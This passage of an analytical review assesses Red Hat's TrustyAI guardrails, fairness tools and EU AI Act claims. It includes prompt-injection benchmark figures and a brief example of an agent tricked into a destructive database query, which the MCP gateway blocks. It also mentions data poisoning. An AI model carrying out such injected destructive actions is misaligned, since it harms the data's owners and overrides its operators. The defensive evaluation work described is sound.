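Using a language model as a judge makes each exchange slower and more expensive. If the judge checks both the message and the answer, each exchange takes three calls to a language model instead of one. A company can save money by using a smaller model as the judge, but Red Hat warns that smaller models may be less accurate on complex cases and advises testing them with realistic examples.

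A judge that applies its policy perfectly can still give bad results if the policy doesn't suit the application. The sample policy forbids messages that contain code, so a software company that copied it would block customers' questions that include code. The policy also requires answers to be "non-controversial", a term that two models could easily apply differently.

### Checks on agents' tool calls

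An AI agent can query a database, send an email or call another program, so checking only the conversation may miss a harmful action. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, describes how to place NeMo Guardrails in front of an agent as a proxy that inspects users' requests without any change to the agent's code. The agent's calls to its tools do not pass through this proxy, so it does not inspect them.

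In version 3.5, Red Hat added checks on those calls as a Technology Preview. The checks run at the MCP Gateway, which passes calls from agents to tools using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. NeMo Guardrails checks each call before it reaches the tool. In Red Hat's example, someone has tricked an agent into trying to run a destructive database query, and the gateway blocks the query.

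An administrator writes the rules once for every agent that uses the gateway, so developers don't have to build the same checks into each agent and can't forget to. The rules don't cover calls that bypass the gateway, and they depend on a separate plug-in that the administrator has to install. If the TrustyAI Operator can't find the plug-in, it reports this in a status field and tries again every 30 seconds. Administrators can look at that field before assuming that the checks are running.

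It is also unclear how well current guardrails can judge tool calls. A call to delete a customer's record may be what the customer asked for or a serious mistake, and its text can be the same in both cases. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai report, tested open-source guardrails on agents and found that judge models still had difficulty detecting faulty function calls. Pattern matching should work better for simple rules, such as never sending a card number to an outside service.

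### What the guardrail tests found

Geada used EvalHub in September 2026 to compare his patterns with a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model that can run without a graphics processor. He ran both on his laptop against a benchmark for prompt injection, built from public datasets on Hugging Face. Red Hat Developer gives the results:

| | Patterns | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 51.1% | 88.9% |
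| Risky prompts blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Harmless prompts allowed | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Median time per check | 14 ms | 45 ms |
| Time within which 95% of checks finished | 21 ms | 294 ms |

Geada called the patterns only marginally better than a coin flip, but that may overstate their performance. Judging by the figures, about 57% of the prompts were risky, so a guardrail that blocked every message would have scored about 57%, higher than the patterns did. He also points out that blocking everything scores 100% on a test set that contains only risky prompts, so a useful benchmark needs plenty of harmless prompts too.

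The classifier is clearly better, and the extra delay of about 30 milliseconds would be hard to notice in a chat. But real traffic contains far fewer attacks than the benchmark. Suppose 1 in 1,000 messages to a bank's chatbot is an attack and the classifier performs as it did in the test. Out of 100,000 messages, it would block 82 of the 100 attacks and about 2,280 harmless messages, so only about one in 29 blocked messages would be an attack. The bank might accept that if blocked customers can rephrase their questions, but it shouldn't treat every blocked message as evidence of bad intent.

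Geada suggests using a few narrow patterns for specific cases and the classifier for everything else. That seems right, as long as the patterns are narrower than the one for passwords.

In October 2026, Red Hat engineers Cyril, Geada and Mac Misiura compared Red Hat's guardrails with a newer alternative, Jev, on safety performance, cost and latency in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026). Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI, answers set questions with a choice, a score, or a yes or no, and gives probabilities, but it doesn't write text. It could therefore offer some of a judge's flexibility without the cost of generating an answer.

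*Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) reports TypeSafe's own figures of 70 to 500 milliseconds per decision and $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, checking a million messages of 200 tokens each would cost $8.40. The DeBERTa classifier has no fee per message, but the customer must provide the hardware. The times aren't directly comparable either, because Geada measured his on a laptop.

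Both Red Hat tests come from people with a stake in the product. Geada helped create TrustyAI, and Red Hat Research Quarterly lists Misiura as an engineer on the TrustyAI team. Geada did publish his code and used public data, so others can repeat the September test.

Outside tests cover related models more than the exact detectors in Red Hat's documentation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models from six developers, including IBM and NVIDIA, on 1,445 prompts. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly. All ten did worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. Geada's benchmark also uses public datasets, so the DeBERTa classifier may do worse in practice than its 88.9% score suggests.

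IBM's larger models have done well on GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that includes tests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the company's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The top three have 5 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while granite-guardian-hap-38m has 38 million, so customers who use the small filter can't assume it would do as well.

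These tests are hard to compare because each uses different prompts and definitions of harm. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that no common standard exists for evaluating guardrail models.

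## Do the tools support Red Hat's claim to responsible AI?

Red Hat has given several reasons for offering TrustyAI and the tools around it. In 2021, Geada and colleagues wanted to explain automated decisions. In its 2024 introduction, Red Hat wrote of "democratizing the design and research of responsible AI tooling", so that people affected by AI could help define what responsible means. When it bought the testing firm Chatterbox Labs in December 2025, Red Hat emphasised "security for AI". For version 3.5, in September 2026, it promised "verifiable safety evidence before deployment".

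A company could achieve any one of these aims without the others. A model that resists every attack can still approve men more often than women, and a bank can explain each refusal in detail while its chatbot leaks account numbers.

### Has the emphasis moved away from fairness?

The tools mostly support Red Hat's claim, judging by the announcements and release notes. Red Hat still ships the fairness tools, but its recent additions are nearly all for testing and filtering language models.

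Most of the 2024 introduction was about an imaginary insurer with a predictive model. Five of the seven tools it described were for that model: explanations, anomaly detection, counterfactuals, bias metrics and drift metrics. The other two, evaluation and guardrails, were for a language model that tutors students in algebra.

In late 2025, Red Hat's *Chapter 3. New features and enhancements*, for version 3.0, still called TrustyAI a "Responsible AI toolkit" and listed fairness metrics first, but its only news about the toolkit itself was full support on two IBM hardware architectures. For version 3.4, Red Hat's *Chapter 2. New features and enhancements* lists NeMo Guardrails and Garak but nothing new for fairness or explanations. The TrustyAI previews in the early-access builds of 3.5 are also for evaluation and guardrails. Red Hat says customers can install the guardrails for agents "without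 the full TrustyAI observability and explainability stack". Red Hat's *Chapter 6. Resolved issues* lists security updates for the two patches since then, 3.5.1 and 3.5.2.

The change is even clearer in the marketing. The blog post announcing 3.5 uses the word "fairness" once, to refer to sharing computing power between workloads, and doesn't mention bias.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. A bias metric is a short formula that doesn't need new features every few months, whereas language models and agents have changed quickly. Red Hat also doesn't list bias monitoring among the features it is removing or phasing out in 3.5.

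Red Hat has kept adding ways to deploy predictive models, but the platform's bias monitoring hasn't kept up and looks more neglected than finished. In version 3.4, Red Hat began fully supporting MLServer, which runs models from popular libraries such as scikit-learn and XGBoost. But bias monitoring still requires OpenVINO Model Server, so a bank can't use it on a credit model deployed with MLServer.

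### The Chatterbox Labs purchase

Red Hat announced its purchase of Chatterbox Labs on 16 December 2025 and didn't disclose the price. Chatterbox Labs was founded in London in 2011. It had raised less than $1 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat acquires AI security startup Chatterbox Labs* (2025), and had fewer than 25 employees, according to FOSS Force's *Red Hat Goes Shopping for AI Safety, Comes Home With Chatterbox Labs*.

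Its main product, AIMI (AI Model Insights), came in a container that customers could connect to a commercial model, such as one of OpenAI's, or to one they had built. For language models, it ran simulated attacks and measured how vulnerable the model was to prompt injection, data leaks and toxic output. SiliconANGLE reported that it also checked for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave when given a certain cue.

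AIMI measured the robustness, fairness and explainability of predictive models. According to FOSS Force, it tested a model in unusual situations, altered the inputs slightly, looked for bias and estimated how likely the model was to reveal private data. The firm also sold guardrails and a dashboard that showed executives the risks of all their models together.

Red Hat bought a second set of fairness tests in a deal it presented mainly as a security purchase. Its announcement doesn't give AIMI's definition of fairness or explain how AIMI turned test results into risk scores, so outsiders can't tell how the fairness score would compare with TrustyAI's metrics.

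Stuart Battersby, the firm's co-founder, said in the announcement that "we cannot allow safety to become a proprietary black box", though AIMI was itself proprietary at the time. In a Q&A about the purchase, Red Hat said it planned to open the technology "over time" but set no date. Neither Chatterbox Labs nor AIMI appears in Red Hat's new-features list for 3.4 or its blog post on 3.5, and the safety scores in the 3.5 model catalogue come from Garak, which was already open source. Engineers may have moved parts of AIMI into EvalHub or the guardrails without saying so, but neither document shows that Red Hat has opened the technology.

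Opening the code matters more now that Red Hat owns Chatterbox Labs. The firm described its metrics as independent, but Red Hat's model catalogue includes the Granite models made by its parent company, IBM. If Red Hat published the tests, outsiders could run them on Granite and competing models and check the scores.

### Who benefits from the open code?

Anyone can read TrustyAI's code. A statistician can check how it calculates a bias metric, and a researcher can repeat Geada's guardrail benchmark.

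Other companies can use the code too. Alauda offers explanations, fairness monitoring, evaluation and guardrails in its own build of TrustyAI, and version 2.2 of its AI platform added drift detection, according to Alauda's release notes. This gives customers some protection, because another vendor could keep maintaining the code if Red Hat removed bias monitoring again, as it did in version 2.7. The AI Alliance's *TrustyAI* page also lists the toolkit as a project, but this is weak evidence of outside interest because IBM co-founded the AI Alliance.

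People affected by AI decisions get much less from this. TrustyAI's code is public, so an applicant refused by a bank can look up the formula for statistical parity difference. But the bank doesn't publish its own figure, its model, or the limit it chose.

The 2024 introduction also doesn't describe any way for such people to take part as applicants or patients. An applicant could in principle join the project's public discussions, but would first have to find out that the bank uses TrustyAI. Red Hat discusses community again in the post *Why trustworthy AI starts with community governance* (Wheeler, 2026), which uses Fedora, a community Linux distribution, as its example. Fedora's policy concerns the project's contributors, so it doesn't give applicants or patients a way to take part.

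IBM took a further step towards outside control with AI Explainability 360, its own open-source explanation toolkit. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) report in *AI Explainability 360* that the LF AI & Data Foundation accepted the toolkit as an incubator project in 2020. The foundation has more than 50 corporate and university members. TrustyAI, by contrast, follows the rules of Red Hat's own community project. Neither arrangement gives a formal role to the people the models are used to assess.

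Counterfactuals are probably the most useful tool for a refused applicant, but the platform's documentation for deployed models doesn't cover them. Red Hat's claim about openness is well supported for engineers and other vendors, but Red Hat has given little evidence that it holds for everyone else.

### Certifications and the EU AI Act

According to the 3.5 blog post, teams can use EvalHub to "generate the certifications industry regulators require", but the post doesn't name a regulator or a certificate. Red Hat also promises "auditable compliance reporting" in its press release.

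The EU AI Act is a useful test because it sets out duties in detail, with the heaviest for "high-risk" systems such as those that assess creditworthiness. Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

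EvalHub can't show that a model meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, an officially designated organisation, called a notified body, must carry it out. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, explains that a notified body may assess only the types of system listed in its designation. A report that a bank produces on its own cluster is not a certificate, though it could be useful evidence for an assessor.

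The Act divides responsibility between the provider of a system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines providers to include companies that develop a system and put it into service under their own name. A bank that builds a credit model on OpenShift AI for its own use is probably both provider and deployer. As provider, it has duties on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, which Out-Law's *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* summarises, and buying Red Hat's platform doesn't transfer these duties to Red Hat.

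The European Commission's *Article 26* summary lists what deployers must do. TrustyAI can help with several of these duties, but can't fulfil any of them by itself:

| Deployer's duty | What the tools can supply | What the organisation still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Bias and drift metrics | Decide which results need action, and report risks to the provider and the authorities |
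| Keep logs for at least six months | Stored requests and predictions | Keep them long enough, and check that they contain what the law requires |
| Provide competent human oversight | Metrics and explanations to read | Train someone and give them the authority to intervene |
| Inform people about AI-assisted decisions | A list of the features that affected a prediction | Notify each person in terms they can understand |

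Before a bank starts using a system to assess creditworthiness, it must also consider how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A benchmark cannot replace this assessment, because the bank has to consider who its customers are and how a wrong refusal would harm them.

Talk of generating certifications could encourage companies to assume, mistakenly, that the vendor handles compliance for them. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an adviser who has helped deployers prepare for the Act writes that many already read the duties as "the vendor's job" and couldn't show how they themselves used, monitored and logged each system. This is one adviser's experience, not a survey, but a dashboard with a pass mark could plausibly make the problem worse.

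Two of the 2026 amendments are directly relevant to TrustyAI. The first widens the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. It previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers deployers, as well as providers of other systems, when the data are strictly necessary and the safeguards are in place. This removes a legal obstacle to measuring bias, but TrustyAI can still measure bias by ethnic origin only if the logged data include it.

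The second amendment prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026. It also covers systems made for other purposes if they could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation lists prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards, but they are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Of the law's requirements, this one probably matches Red Hat's newer tools most closely. A provider could use guardrails to block prompts for such material and EvalHub to measure how many get through. But TrustyAI's guardrails check only text, so the provider would need another tool to check the images.

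### What evidence is there that the tools change decisions?

None of the 2024 introduction, the Chatterbox Labs announcement and the 3.5 blog post names a customer that found or corrected a biased model with TrustyAI, or cites an independent audit. Red Hat's example of an insurer is imaginary and only illustrates how the tools could work together. Some customers may well have found or corrected biased models in private, since few banks would want to advertise that their model had discriminated.

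IBM has published more about AI Explainability 360, which it released in 2019. Arya and colleagues describe several uses in its first two years:

- A semiconductor manufacturer used it to build a more accurate decision tree for predicting chip quality. Engineers then controlled the factors it identified more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.
- The IT division of a large corporation used it to investigate why a model had misclassified customer complaints. Experts found about 80% of the explanations reasonable, against 40% with an earlier method that resembled LIME.
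- A major financial regulator consulted the team while considering how to update its rules on explaining AI models.

The team also won a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, to predict who would repay a home-equity loan and explain the predictions. Its model consisted of two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, while the best models reached about 74%. To test the explanations, FICO showed them to data scientists and measured how accurately and quickly they could work out the model's predictions. TrustyAI's paper lacks this sort of evidence. The team's model also suggests an alternative to much of what TrustyAI does, since a lender that can accept slightly lower accuracy could use a model simple enough to read and wouldn't need LIME or SHAP to explain it.

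IBM's record has weaknesses too. IBM researchers wrote it, most of the organisations are anonymous, and the account of the semiconductor case doesn't mention a control group, so other changes at the factory may have contributed to the gain. Users had downloaded the toolkit 26,218 times by September 2021, but download counts include people who tried it once, and the figure is now five years old. None of the cases shows that anyone received a fairer decision. Even so, the paper reports results that readers can question, and Red Hat could publish something similar for TrustyAI.

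### Are built-in tools more likely to be used?

The best argument for Red Hat's approach is that people tend to use the tools they already have. A team that has to install a separate toolkit, export its data and write its own monitoring code may never do it. OpenShift AI already runs the model and can send its predictions to TrustyAI automatically. Red Hat also suggests connecting the metrics to the deployment process, so that a worrying result triggers a response even if nobody remembers to check. IBM took a similar view and built AI Explainability 360 into Cloud Pak for Data, one of its commercial platforms.

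The argument is convincing for some of the tools. The model catalogue shows customers Garak scores automatically, but to monitor bias they have to set up the service in each project and choose the groups to compare. If convenience determines what people use, OpenShift AI customers will probably check for toxic language more often than for unequal treatment.

A metric could also replace a decision about what is fair, as Red Hat's insurance example shows. The insurer looks for race or gender among the reasons for a denied claim and checks that the claim resembles the training data. If the prediction passes both checks, Red Hat treats it as "fair and reliable". Neither check can establish that, because a model can discriminate through a proxy such as postcode.

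In the same example, Red Hat says that if acceptance rates differ between racial groups, the insurer probably needs to retrain the model or rethink its design. But the rates might differ because sales agents sold one group policies that exclude the most common claims. Retraining the model to equalise the rates would then improve the metric without changing the sales practice. The insurer has to find out why the rates differ and decide what it owes those customers, and an automatic response makes it easier to skip both steps.

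Red Hat could fairly reply that without the metric, the insurer might never have noticed the difference. That is a good reason to measure bias, as long as someone has to act on the result. For example, the insurer could require a named manager to investigate every large disparity and record why the company accepted or corrected it. TrustyAI could supply the figures, but the insurer would have to write and enforce the rule.
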